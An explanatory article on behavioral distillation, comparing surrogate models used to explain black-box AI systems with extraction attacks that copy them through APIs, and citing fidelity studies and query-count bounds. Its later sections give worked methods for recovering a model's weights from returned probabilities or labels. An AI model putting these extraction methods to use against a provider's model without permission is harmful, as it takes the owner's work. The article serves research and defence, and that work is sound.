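# Behavioral distillation for explaining AI models and for copying them

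## Why explaining a model and copying it begin the same way

Behavioral distillation means training one AI model to reproduce what another does, using only the other model's inputs and outputs. Auditors and researchers use it to understand models whose internals they cannot inspect. Developers use it to make cheaper versions of their own models, and some use it to copy models that belong to somebody else. In every case, they begin by sending inputs to a model, recording its outputs, and training a second model on that record.

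The phrase "model extraction" has come to mean both explaining a model and copying it. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, used it for a kind of theft. Their adversary has no prior knowledge of a model's parameters or training data, and tries to duplicate the model by sending it inputs and reading its predictions. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, used it for a way of interpreting a model. They fitted a decision tree, a flowchart of yes-or-no tests, to the answers of a more complicated model so that a data scientist could read the tree and find faults in the original. Both methods rely on being able to choose a model's inputs and see its outputs.

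### Terms

A model can be treated as a function $f$ that takes an input $x$ and returns an output $f(x)$. For example, it might take a patient's medical record and return "high risk", or take a passage of text and return the next word. The weights are the numbers, set during training, that define the function, and anyone who has them can run the model. Companies that sell access to a model often keep the weights on their own servers and let outsiders use it through an API, an interface that accepts inputs and returns outputs. Each call to the API is a query, and a user's query budget is the number of queries they can afford or the provider allows.

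The teacher, or target, is the model whose behavior someone wants to approximate. A student is a model trained on the teacher's outputs to gain its abilities. A surrogate is, more broadly, any model fitted to imitate a target, whether to explain, study or replace it.

How much a query yields depends on the form of the answer. A classifier, or a language model choosing its next token (a word or piece of a word), first computes a raw score for every candidate. These scores are the logits, written $z_i$. A standard formula, the softmax, turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

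$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j)}$$

The logarithm of $p_i$ is the log-probability. It equals the logit minus an amount that is the same for every candidate, so log-probabilities preserve the differences between logits but not their overall level. Ba and Caruana, in *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?*, give an example with three candidates. Logits of 10, 20 and 30 produce probabilities of roughly 0.000000002, 0.00004 and 0.9999. Logits of −10, 0 and 10 produce exactly the same probabilities, although the network has scored the two cases very differently. An API can give an outsider, from most information to least, the logits, the probabilities, a few of the largest log-probabilities, or only the winning label or text.

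### The shared objective

Both kinds of model extraction look for a surrogate $g$ that solves the same problem:

$$g^* = \arg\min_{g \in G} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\big[\ell(g(x), f(x))\big]$$

The goal is to choose, from a class $G$ of permitted models, the one whose outputs differ least from the target's, on average, over inputs drawn from a distribution $P$. The loss $\ell$ measures the difference on a single input. Nobody can compute the average over every possible input, so people average over the inputs they have sent to the target.

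Ordinary training compares a model's output with a true label, such as whether the patient developed diabetes. This formula instead uses the target's output as the label, whether or not it is correct. As Ba and Caruana point out, a perfect mimic therefore repeats the target's mistakes.

The choice of loss follows from what the target returns. If it returns only labels, the natural loss is 0 when the two models agree and 1 when they differ. If it returns probabilities, the usual choice is cross-entropy. Google's *Gemma 2* (2024), a report on a family of openly released language models, gives this as the loss for training small models on a large one's predictions. If $f_k(x)$ is the probability that the teacher gives to token $k$ after the text $x$, and $g_k(x)$ is the student's probability for the same token, the loss is:

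$$\ell(g(x), f(x)) = -\sum_k f_k(x)\,\log g_k(x)$$

The sum is smallest when the student gives every token the same probability as the teacher. Security researchers describe extraction in much the same terms. In *SoK*, a review of 25 attacks that use explanations, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) give its common aim as building either a surrogate that agrees with the target on some distribution of queries or a model that computes the same function.

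People first trained models this way to save money. In 2006, Cristian Buciluă, Rich Caruana and Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil showed that one small network could imitate a large collection of models, which they called "model compression". Hinton, Vinyals and Dean developed the idea in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) and called it distillation. On a test of handwritten digits, their large network made 67 errors and a smaller one trained in the normal way made 146. The smaller network made only 74 when they also trained it to match the large one's probabilities. They attributed the improvement to the information in the probabilities of wrong answers. A network may give a picture of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but still many times the chance of being a carrot, and the smaller network can learn from that ratio how the large one generalizes.

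AI companies now routinely distill their own models. According to Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the models of "Flash" size and below learned from a teacher's next-token probabilities, which were kept for only a limited number of candidate tokens to save storage. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes six smaller models that learned from two larger ones, first by imitating their answers and then by matching their logits on text the smaller models had produced. A company can record any output it likes when distilling its own model, while an outsider gets only what the API returns.

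### Where the uses part

Explaining and copying differ most clearly in the class $G$. An explainer needs a surrogate that a person can read. Bastani and colleagues studied a diabetes model that took 384 features of each patient, and the tree they showed users had 31 nodes. A tree of that size will miss some of what the original does, but the explainer accepts the loss to get a model that people can follow. A copier doesn't need readability and will use the most capable class that the budget allows. The copy need not be as big as the original. Ba and Caruana report that the small networks in the 2006 work were often as accurate as collections with a thousand times more parameters.

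The distribution $P$ determines which parts of the target's behavior the surrogate has to get right. Tramèr and colleagues tested their copies both on inputs resembling the training data and on inputs drawn uniformly from all those the model would accept, because a copy can do well on the first kind and badly on the second. Bastani and colleagues estimated $P$ from real patient records, so their tree describes how the model treats patients like those and may be a poor guide to how it treats anyone else. Someone copying a model chooses $P$ to suit the copy's purpose, which could be a single profitable skill such as writing code.

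A student can, however, learn something about inputs outside $P$. Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from a student's training images. The student then got 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test wrong, mostly because it had learned to guess "3" too rarely. When they raised a single number in the network to correct for that, it got only 14 wrong. That figure is optimistic because they chose the correction using test results, and the experiment used small networks and simple images. Still, the student had learned what a 3 looks like without seeing one, presumably from the small probabilities of "3" that the teacher gave to other digits. A provider who refuses queries on one subject therefore cannot assume that a copy will know nothing about it, at least where the API returns probabilities.

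For small models, the number of queries does not separate explaining from copying. The attacks that Tramèr and colleagues ran on two commercial services took between 650 and 4,013 queries each. Bastani and colleagues drew 1,000 fresh inputs to choose each of the 15 splits in their 31-node diabetes tree, so their explanation took at least 15,000 queries, several times more than any of those attacks. With large language models, copying can take far more queries. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes campaigns by three rival laboratories that came to more than 16 million exchanges.

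The remaining difference is permission, which concerns the people involved and does not appear in the formula. Anthropic calls distillation legitimate when laboratories apply it to their own models, as they routinely do, and illicit when a competitor uses it to take abilities from someone else's. Anthropic has an obvious commercial interest in where that line falls, but the distinction is usable. "Adversarial distillation" is a convenient name for distillation without the permission of the teacher's owner. But permission does not distinguish explaining from copying. Tramèr and colleagues carried out their "thefts" on models they had trained in their own accounts, and told the affected services what they found. An outside auditor who probes a lender's model against the lender's wishes is explaining it without permission.

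### Accuracy, fidelity and functional equivalence

Copiers do not all want the same thing. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, separated two motives. A thief wants the use of the model without the cost of building it. Someone engaged in reconnaissance wants a stand-in to study at leisure, for instance to find inputs that will fool the original or to work out whose records went into its training. From these motives come three goals, in rising order of difficulty:

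- Task accuracy is the probability that the copy's answer is correct, $\Pr[g(x) = y]$, where $y$ is the true label. This is what a thief needs for a useful product.
- Fidelity is the probability that the copy's answer is the same as the target's, $\Pr[g(x) = f(x)]$, over some chosen distribution of inputs. A stand-in for studying the target needs this.
- Functional equivalence means that $g(x) = f(x)$ for every possible input, including inputs that nobody would ordinarily send.

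Accuracy and fidelity are different goals whenever the target makes mistakes. *In Model Extraction, Don't Just Ask 'How?'* (Jagielski and Papernot, 2020) illustrates this with a scatter of points and three lines. The blue line is the target's boundary between two classes, and it puts four of the points on the wrong side. A green line runs at a slightly different angle but classifies every point as the blue one does, errors included, so its fidelity on those points is perfect. An orange line classifies all the points correctly, so it disagrees with the target on four of them. A thief would prefer the orange line, while someone planning a further attack would prefer the green one.

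Fidelity and accuracy constrain each other. If a target model is right 90% of the time, a surrogate that agrees with it on 95% of the same inputs must have an accuracy between 85% and 95%. A model that is always right would agree with the target on only 90%. A surrogate with high fidelity to a good model is therefore fairly accurate itself, so an explanatory surrogate that is faithful enough can become worth stealing.

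Someone who sees only a model's inputs and outputs can at most build a functionally equivalent copy. They can't recover the exact weights, because many different sets of weights compute the same function. Jagielski and colleagues note that in a common type of network, doubling the weights leading into a neuron and halving the weights leading out leaves the network's outputs unchanged. Training on the target's answers normally doesn't achieve even functional equivalence. Jagielski and Papernot report that running an owner's entire training procedure twice produced two different networks, because of random starting weights, the random order of the data and small irregularities in the hardware. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites 93.4% as the highest fidelity that a replica reached when the copier had all the training data and settings.

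An explainer needs fidelity to the model on the inputs that the explanation is supposed to cover. Predicting the true answers more accurately than the model does not help, and it can do harm. The diabetes model in Bastani and colleagues' study was poor, with an F1 score of 0.24, where 1 is perfect. A tree that predicted diabetes better would have been a better product but a worse explanation, because it would have hidden the errors that a data scientist was looking for. Hinton and colleagues found that adding a small reward for the true answer improves a student, because a student too small to match its teacher exactly does well to err towards the truth. In a surrogate meant to explain the teacher, erring towards the truth would be a defect, because it would hide the teacher's errors.

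Most people explaining a model don't need functional equivalence, and a 31-node tree could rarely provide it. An auditor searching for rare behavior does need it, for example when a model treats applicants differently if a particular phrase appears in the form. A surrogate could agree with that model on 99.9% of ordinary inputs and still miss this behavior. The auditor would also struggle to confirm that a surrogate was equivalent. Jagielski and colleagues prove that testing two neural networks for equivalence is NP-hard in general, even for someone who has the weights of both. No efficient method is known for NP-hard problems, and most computer scientists expect that none exists.

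So the explainer has the same goal as someone who copies a model for reconnaissance, and that goal differs only partly from a thief's. The explainer also needs the result to be something people can understand.

### What a provider has to decide

A provider can return an explanation along with a model's answer. For example, a lender might tell a rejected applicant that the loan would have been approved with 3,000 more in yearly income. This is a counterfactual explanation, the smallest change that would have altered the decision. It shows the applicant what to change. Someone copying the model could send the same application and learn that the boundary between "no" and "yes" runs between two known points, the original application and the altered one, which tells them more than a refusal alone. Oksuz and colleagues make the general point that explanations are useful because they reveal structure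 that a label does not, and that an attacker can use the same structure.

Withholding explanations also has a downside. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) warns that companies afraid of extraction may avoid readable models and stay with opaque ones whose explanations do not match what the model does. It proposes aiming for a model that gives a completely faithful explanation of each decision but that an attacker cannot reconstruct from a few queries. This is plausible for an applicant, who needs one explanation of one decision. It is harder for an auditor studying the overall pattern, who, like a copier, needs many answers over a wide range of inputs.

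An output can be more useful for copying a model than for explaining it. A full list of probabilities is valuable training material for a student model, but a rejected applicant learns very little from it. To measure how much an explanation helps an attacker, Oksuz and colleagues would compare the same attacker with and without it, holding prior knowledge and the query budget fixed. A provider also needs to measure how much the same output improves an applicant's or an auditor's understanding, so that it can decide which outputs help the explainer more than the copier.

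## Building a surrogate that explains a model, and testing whether it does

People can read a decision tree, so researchers have long used trees as surrogates. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) presented TREPAN, an algorithm that queries a trained neural network and grows a tree from its outputs. The resulting trees agreed closely with the networks and stayed readable. Bastani and colleagues used the same principle to extract their diabetes tree.

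The queries make up for a shortage of data. Bastani and colleagues had only 404 patients to train on, or about 25 for each of the tree's 16 leaves, or end points. With so few patients, chance patterns in the data would determine the tests lower in the tree. Querying the model lets researchers invent more patients and see how it classifies them.

### Growing a tree from a model's answers

The invented patients have to be plausible, so they come from the distribution $P$ estimated from real records. Bastani and colleagues model $P$ as a mixture of Gaussians, a sum of bell-shaped distributions. Features vary independently within each Gaussian, so some invented patients will combine features in ways that real patients rarely do.

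The tree starts as a single leaf that gives every patient the model's most common answer. To split a leaf, the algorithm draws $n$ new patients who meet every condition on the path to it, such as being over 50 and having high cholesterol, and gets the model's label for each. It then looks for the feature $i$ and threshold $t$ that best separate the model's answers. If $C$ stands for the conditions on the path, the impurity of the leaf is:

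$$H(C) = \Big(1 - \sum_y \Pr[f(x)=y \mid C]^2\Big)\,\Pr[C]$$

The bracket is 0 when the model gives all these patients the same answer, and 0.5 when it divides them evenly between two answers. The factor $\Pr[C]$ gives more weight to leaves that cover more patients. The gain from a split is the impurity it removes:

$$G(i,t) = H(C) - H(C \wedge x_i \le t) - H(C \wedge x_i > t)$$

Suppose a leaf covers 40% of patients and the model calls half of them high risk. Its impurity is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. A test that divides these patients into two equal groups, one 90% high risk and the other 10%, leaves an impurity of 0.036 in each group, so the gain is 0.2 − 2 × 0.036 = 0.128. The algorithm splits the leaf with the largest gain and repeats until the tree reaches its chosen size or no split reduces impurity.

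An older method, "born-again trees", also labels invented inputs, but it draws them from the whole distribution and discards those that don't fit the path. Deep in the tree, it discards nearly all of them. Bastani and colleagues instead limit each bell curve to the range that the path allows before drawing from it, so every draw is usable. They prove that as $n$ grows, the tree approaches the one that the same procedure would grow from unlimited data, but this doesn't guarantee that the tree matches the model.

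Their trees had higher fidelity than those grown by CART, the standard tree-growing algorithm, in all twelve additional comparisons they ran, though some of the margins were small. For a breast cancer model, the F1 score for agreement with the target was 0.957, against CART's 0.945. For a prostate cancer model with data on only 97 patients, it was 0.900, against CART's 0.818.

They tested stability by extracting ten trees from the diabetes model and counting how often the same position in two trees held the same test, with the same feature and threshold. With $n$ = 20,000 the share was 0.67, against 0.25 for born-again trees. With $n$ = 2,000 it was 0.52, against 0.22. These are large improvements, but even with $n$ = 20,000 a third of the tests changed from run to run, and a 31-node tree would take at least 300,000 queries. The tree shown in the user study used only $n$ = 1,000, so readers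 should not attach much meaning to any single test in it without checking that test against the model.

In the user study, 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning answered questions about the diabetes tree and about a rule list, a shorter surrogate made of "if, else if" statements. On a question that required working out which parts of the surrogate applied to a particular group of patients, 91% were right with the tree and 65% with the list. Bastani and colleagues also checked the surrogates' answers against the original model, and the tree was right on all four questions they could check, while the rule list was right on three. The study shows that people trained in machine learning can read such a tree, but it did not test whether doctors can, or whether readers find faults they were not told to look for.

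The researchers did find a fault themselves. Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, the tree classified those with any of several unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection, as low risk. A physician said these diagnoses have no known connection with diabetes, and suggested that patients who had one had seen a doctor in the past year and perhaps received advice. Consistent with this, the data showed that patients in that group with no previous visit had a higher risk than patients with one. A hospital using the model to decide who needs preventive care would have passed over some patients who needed it.

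A ranking of features by overall influence would not have revealed this fault, because none of the features in that part of the tree were among the model's 40 most influential. Abdominal pain, one of the diagnoses involved, had a correlation of +0.008 with high risk across all patients but −0.098 within the group. The tree revealed the pattern because it splits patients into groups before testing the next feature.

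### Explaining one decision at a time

Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, call an explanation global if it covers a model's whole logic and local if it covers a single decision. The best-known local method is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*. It solves the same problem as other forms of extraction, but replaces the distribution of all inputs with a neighborhood $D(x)$ around the one input $x$:

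$$g_x = \arg\min_{g \in G} \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(x)}\big[\ell(g(z), f(z))\big]$$

Suppose a model labels film reviews as positive or negative. LIME makes many copies of one review, deletes random words from each, and gets the model's answer to each copy. It then fits a linear model to these answers, in which each remaining word adds or subtracts a fixed amount and only a few words can have any effect. The words with the largest coefficients are the explanation. Each coefficient is an attribution, a score for how much one part of the input influenced the output.

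A straight line can approximate a complicated model over a small enough region, so a local surrogate can be much simpler than a global one. It can still reveal a serious fault. Guidotti and colleagues describe a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. But the explanation holds only near the input $x$, and it depends on which nearby inputs happen to be sampled. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies this sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

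### Same answers, different reasons

A surrogate can match a model's answers while relying on different inputs. Bastani and colleagues studied a program that balances a pole on a moving cart, and found that the cart's position and speed were so closely related in its training runs that the program could use either one. A surrogate of such a program could use speed where the original used position, and their answers would match until someone changed the cart's position without changing its speed, or the reverse.

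In *Interpreting Random Forests*, Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026) looked for such mismatches systematically. They compared 12 ways of simplifying a random forest, a model that combines the answers of many decision trees, on 11 kinds of simulated data and 67 real data sets. In one simulation, the outcome depended on only two of 20 variables. RuleFit matched the forest's predictions best there, but the variables it used were a poor match for the forest's. On many tasks, the forest's most typical tree used similar variables to the forest but agreed poorly with its predictions. Mairhöfer and colleagues conclude that agreement on predictions is not enough to explain a forest.

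Researchers cannot examine the internals of a closed language model, so they often study an openly released one instead and hope that the findings carry over. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) measured how well this works for eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. They call the open model a surrogate, although they did not train it on the closed model's answers. A model distilled from the closed one might do better.

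Their main test used BoolQ, a set of 3,270 true-or-false questions, each with a passage of text to answer from. For each model $M$ and prompt $x$, they computed the log-odds, a measure of how strongly the model favors "true":

$$\ell_M(x) = \log P_M(\text{true} \mid x) - \log P_M(\text{false} \mid x)$$

This needs only two log-probabilities. They then deleted one sentence at a time from the prompt and measured the change. If $x_{\setminus i}$ is the prompt without sentence $i$, the attribution for that sentence is:

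$$\Delta\ell_M(x,i) = \ell_M(x) - \ell_M(x_{\setminus i})$$

A positive value means that the sentence pushed the model towards "true". For a surrogate $S$ and a target $T$, they defined two measures:

$$F_{\text{pred}} = r^2(\ell_S, \ell_T) \qquad F_{\text{attr}} = r^2(\Delta\ell_S, \Delta\ell_T)$$

Here $r^2$ is the squared correlation, the share of the variation in one model's numbers that a linear function of the other's can account for. This measure of prediction fidelity is stricter than counting how often two models give the same answer, because it also compares how strongly they favor that answer.

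Across the 55 possible pairs of models, the median prediction fidelity was 0.718 and the median attribution fidelity was 0.451. Deleting single words instead of sentences reduced attribution fidelity to 0.168. Prediction fidelity was higher than attribution fidelity in 360 of 385 comparisons across BoolQ and three other benchmarks.

Random noise does not explain the shortfall in attribution fidelity. The researchers ran every model five more times and found that even the least repeatable pair, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, could have reached 0.913. Some of the 0.451 is trivial agreement, because deleting the question itself moves almost any model away from its answer. When the researchers shuffled attributions among sentences matched on role in the prompt, position and answers, 0.175 remained. Comparing only sentences of the passage removes nearly all of this effect, and attribution fidelity was then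 0.404, against 0.017 after shuffling. The 0.404 is the best single figure for how far two models relied on the same evidence.

The gap between 0.718 and 0.451 is harder to interpret than it looks. Suppose two models both answer most questions correctly. Their log-odds will then form two clusters, one for "true" questions and one for "false", and the distance between the clusters alone produces a high correlation. Attributions are differences between two log-odds for the same question, so most of this effect cancels out. Chlenski and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison within each class of answer:

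| BoolQ questions included | Prediction fidelity | Attribution fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Correct answer is "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Correct answer is "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| "True", and both models right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| "False", and both models right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

Within a class, most of the gap disappears, and among questions both models got right, it reverses. High prediction fidelity over all questions mostly means the models give the same answers. It is still useful for choosing a stand-in, because pairs that scored well on it nearly always scored well on attributions too. But it greatly overstates how well one model explains another. Even in the most favorable row of the table, nearly half of the variation in one model's attributions is not matched in the other's.

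Training may explain why models differ in this way, because it rewards a model for reaching the right answer, and a passage often supports that answer in more than one place. Suppose the question is whether a bridge is the longest in its country. One sentence may give its length and another may call it a record-holder, and two models can both answer "true" while depending on different sentences. Chlenski and colleagues looked for the difference inside the open models. A model turns its input into a long list of numbers, and the log-odds measure how far that list lies along a true–false direction. Deleting a sentence from the passage shifted the list by fairly similar amounts in different models (an $r^2$ of 0.599), but the angle between the shift and the true–false direction agreed poorly (0.137). Chlenski and colleagues suggest that training aligns models where the answer is read off and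 lets them differ more elsewhere. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it directly.

Attention weights are numbers inside a language model that set how much each token draws on earlier ones. They are weak evidence of how much a sentence affects an answer, and almost no evidence of whether it supports or undermines that answer. The weights agreed very closely between open models, with a median of 0.904, yet one model's attention accounted for only 0.2% of the variation in another's attributions. One reason is that an attention weight is never negative, so a sentence that supports an answer can receive the same attention as one that undermines it. When the researchers ignored the direction of each effect and looked only at its size, simple attention scores accounted for 12% to 14% of the variation on passage sentences.

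An average over all prompts also hides cases where a stand-in works well. Chlenski and colleagues used an open model, Qwen 2.5-14B, to predict which sentence of the passage mattered most to GPT-4o. They ranked the prompts by how heavily Qwen's own answer depended on a single sentence. In the top third, Qwen identified GPT-4o's most influential sentence 82% of the time, compared with 29% for chance and 63% for choosing the sentence that shares the most words with the question. In the other two-thirds, Qwen was right 47% of the time. Qwen's confidence in its answer did not predict when it would succeed.

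The most important limit for an auditor is that Qwen was worse at explaining mistakes it didn't share. Even in that favorable third, when a closed model answered wrongly and Qwen answered correctly, Qwen found the influential sentence only 40% to 49% of the time. When Qwen made the same mistake, it found the sentence 66% to 80% of the time. Auditors usually want to know why a model went wrong, so a stand-in that doesn't go wrong in the same way is little help to them.

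These results all come from tasks with a few fixed answers. Deleting sentences can also produce text unlike anything a model normally receives. The closed models in the study are well behind those of late 2026, and Chlenski and colleagues had to leave out the Claude and GPT-5 families because their APIs don't return log-probabilities.

### When a cheaper model's explanation is good enough

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) reached a more encouraging result in *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*. LIME typically needs about 1,000 queries per explanation, so explaining 50 of GPT-4o's answers would take 50,000 queries and cost more than $100. To reduce this cost, they ran LIME and a similar method, Kernel SHAP, on a cheaper "proxy" model and used its explanations for the expensive model. They report over 90% fidelity to the expensive model's own explanations at 88.2% lower cost.

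The method depends on screening the proxy for each new task. It compares the proxy's explanations with the target's on up to 50 inputs, and accepts the proxy only if a statistical test shows with 99% confidence that the proxy reaches at least 90% of the target's score. For each later input, it checks whether the two models give the same answer. If they don't, it queries the target for its own explanation at full price. The savings therefore vary with the task. For GPT-4o on multiple-choice exam questions, the method cost between 18% and 29% of the full price, depending on how the proxies were chosen and run.

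The two studies measure different things. Chlenski and colleagues compared two models' attributions sentence by sentence. Liu and colleagues measured how often the linear model that LIME had fitted to the proxy predicted the target's answers to altered inputs, then divided that score by the score of the target's own explanation. If GPT-4o's own explanation predicts 80% of its answers, a proxy explanation needs to predict only 72% to reach the 90% mark. Two linear models with quite different coefficients can also predict the same labels, particularly if deleting a few words seldom changes the answer. A high score on this test is therefore compatible with the modest agreement that Chlenski and colleagues found.

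The studies also cover different inputs. Liu and colleagues use the proxy only where the models agree, while the headline figures from Chlenski and colleagues include every question. This explains part of the difference in results, but probably not much. When Chlenski and colleagues kept only the questions that both models answered correctly, median attribution fidelity rose from 0.451 to 0.586.

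The purpose of an explanation determines which result matters. Liu and colleagues used a proxy's explanations to find harmful examples that an attacker had planted in GPT-4o's prompts. On a sentiment task, removing the examples the proxy picked out brought accuracy back to 94.0%, compared with 94.2% using GPT-4o's own explanations and 87.1% using random deletion. A proxy is good enough for this because anyone can check afterwards whether accuracy recovered. It gives much weaker support to a claim that a closed model rejected an applicant because of a particular sentence.

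### Fitting a formula to one question

An auditor with a specific suspicion can fit a small surrogate directly to the target instead of using a stand-in. In *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models still adjust estimates of kidney function by race, as a standard equation did until medical societies rejected the practice. They invented 20,000 patients with random values for age, sex, race (Black or White) and creatinine, a substance that the kidneys remove from the blood. They described each patient in a prompt, asked three models for an estimate, and fitted a regression to the answers.

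The formula they fitted multiplies the estimate by a factor if the patient is Black. A factor of 1 would mean race made no difference. They found 1.153 for GPT-4, 1.227 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 1.008 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The rejected equation used 1.159, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet's adjustment was larger than the one doctors had abandoned. An estimate that is too high can hide kidney disease and delay treatment. Companies have since replaced all three models, so the figures matter less than the method. The researchers assigned race at random, so it could not be a proxy for another feature, unlike the nail infection, which was a proxy for a visit to the doctor.

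A surrogate like this can test only for the effects its designer included. Han and colleagues point out that finding no bias does not show there is none, since they may have left out the variable that matters or fitted the wrong kind of formula. They also see an advantage in their formulas giving smooth estimates where the language models' answers cluster around certain values. The smoothing may help someone who wants to use the formula, but it hides part of the model's behavior from someone who wants to understand the model.

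### A good copy and a good explanation

A buyer of a copied model would mostly want it to give the same answers as the original. A copy can do that and still explain the original poorly, if it reaches its answers from different evidence. Copying a model therefore does not by itself explain it, and a provider that limits output enough to prevent competitive copies may still leave enough for someone to explain the model.

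The diabetes tree, by contrast, had no value as a product because it reproduced a poor predictor, but it exposed a fault that could have harmed patients. A small surrogate can also be a useful product. When a valuable skill fits into a short formula, that formula both explains the model and copies the skill. Han and colleagues also asked the three models about heart disease, fitted a linear formula with 20 risk factors, and tested it on the records of 357,113 people in Britain. The formula based on GPT-4 ranked people by risk slightly better than two standard medical calculators, scoring 0.736 against 0.726 and 0.720, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It also ran at least 900 times faster than querying a language model.

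Explaining a model and copying it also require different levels of access. To check an attribution, an auditor has to change an input and see how the target itself responds. On BoolQ, that takes one query for the full prompt and about eight for the deletions, so checking 200 prompts would take roughly 1,900 queries. A provider could allow that many without giving away enough data to train a general-purpose language model, but it could be enough to copy an entire small classifier.

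### Tests to run before trusting a surrogate's explanation

- Measure fidelity on new inputs from the population that the explanation is meant to cover. Report it separately for each answer, and compare it with a surrogate that always gives the most common answer.
- Take a sample of inputs, delete or change one part at a time, and compare the target's responses with the surrogate's. Shuffle the attributions to see how much agreement arises by chance, and repeat the queries to see how far the target agrees with itself.
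- Examine the cases that the target gets wrong as a separate group. If the surrogate gets them right, do not use it to explain them.
- Build the surrogate several times from fresh samples and discard any finding that does not recur.
- Turn each important finding into a prediction and test it on the target. If the surrogate implies that race raises an estimate by 15%, change only the race in new prompts and see whether the estimate moves.
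- Ask the people who will use the explanation to answer questions with it, and check their answers against the target.
- List the inputs that nobody tried. A surrogate gives no assurance about behavior that its queries never triggered.

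## How many plain answers it takes to reconstruct a model

A few dozen predictions, even without explanations, can be enough to reconstruct a simple model exactly. Nobody has reconstructed a large language model from its answers, although competitors imitate these models.

### Solving for a small model's weights

Logistic regression is a common model for yes-or-no decisions. It gives each of the $d$ features a weight, adds up the weighted features and a constant $b$, and converts the total into a probability:

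$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+b)}}$$

Tramèr and colleagues ran this formula backwards:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = w\cdot x + b$$

Anyone can calculate the left side from the API's answer. The right side is linear in the unknown weights, so each query supplies one linear equation. With $d$ weights and one constant to find, $d+1$ well-chosen queries are enough.

Suppose a model has two features, with weights $w = (2, -1)$ and $b = 0.5$. An outsider who knows none of these numbers sends three inputs:

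| Input | Probability returned | $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ | What it equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.622 | 0.498 | $b$ |
| (1, 0) | 0.924 | 2.498 | $w_1 + b$ |
| (0, 1) | 0.378 | −0.498 | $w_2 + b$ |

Subtracting the first row from the other two gives $w$ = (2.000, −0.996), with $b$ = 0.498. The small errors come from the API rounding its probabilities to three decimal places.

Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average, and never more than 113, to copy logistic regressions trained on a range of public data sets. The copies' probabilities differed from the originals' by less than a billionth. Copying a handwritten-digit classifier on Amazon's service took them 70 seconds and cost about seven cents, and the copy agreed with the original on every input they tested. The number of queries depends on the number of features, not the amount of training data, so spending more on data doesn't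 make a model harder to copy.

Decision trees don't yield equations like these, but the service BigML returned a confidence score with each prediction. Many leaves had a unique score, so the score showed which leaf an input had reached. Tramèr and colleagues could map the whole tree by changing one feature at a time and watching for a new score. A tree with 318 leaves took 101,057 queries, or 29,609 with a BigML option that accepts inputs with some features missing.

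### What rounding and labels change

Rounding is weak protection against copying. If the API in the example returned only two decimal places, the outsider would still get $w$ = (1.95, −0.98) and $b$ = 0.49. In tests on models with several classes, Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding to four or five places made no difference. Rounding to two or three places made the copies worse, but still much better than copies made from labels.

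An attacker needs more queries when the model returns only labels. In the example, the three labels would be "yes", "yes" and "no", which show only that the boundary passes somewhere between (0, 0) and (0, 1). The attacker can test a point in between, keep the half that contains the boundary, and repeat. Ten such queries narrow its position to about a thousandth of the original gap. A search in each direction eventually determines the boundary, but the attacker can't learn the overall scale of the weights from labels, because doubling $w$ and $b$ would change the probabilities and leave every label the same.

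A search of this kind took about 2,050 queries on average for logistic regressions, 50 times as many as with probabilities. Tramèr and colleagues also tried an approach that needs fewer queries, taken from active learning, a field that studies which examples are most worth paying people to label. They trained a surrogate on a few answers, queried the target on the inputs where the surrogate was least certain, and retrained. With 827 queries on average, the surrogate matched the target on more than 99% of inputs. Chandrasekaran and colleagues formalized the parallel between extraction and active learning in 2020. On small neural networks, however, Tramèr and colleagues found that choosing queries this way was little better than choosing them at random.

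### A lower limit on the number of queries

Counting gives a minimum for exact reconstruction. If a model has $k$ unknown parameters and each answer reveals $m$ numbers, the number of queries $q$ must satisfy:

$$q \ge \frac{k}{m}$$

Tramèr and colleagues used 650 queries to recover Amazon's digit model, which had 64 features and 10 classes, and therefore 650 parameters. Each answer contained 10 probabilities, so recovering the model required at least 65 queries.

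A label reveals less than a number does. A choice among $c$ labels carries at most $\log_2 c$ bits, so finding $k$ parameters to $t$ binary digits each requires:

$$q \ge \frac{k\,t}{\log_2 c}$$

For 41 parameters, 20 binary digits and two labels, the minimum is 820 queries.

The same calculation for a language model gives a lower minimum than its owner might expect. Suppose a model has 7 billion parameters of 16 bits each and returns only text, from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. Each token carries at most 16.6 bits, so recovering all the parameters would take at least about 6.7 billion tokens. The 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported would reach that total if they averaged about 420 tokens each. Real text is predictable and carries far fewer bits per token, so the true minimum is higher. But the main obstacle is that nobody knows how to work back from a language model's answers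 to its parameters.

### Networks that researchers can recover exactly

Researchers know how to reconstruct one type of neural network, the ReLU network, from plain answers. Each neuron in a ReLU network computes a weighted sum of its inputs, then outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. As the network's input moves along a straight line, its output changes at a constant rate until a neuron switches on or off. The rate then changes by an amount that depends on that neuron's weights.

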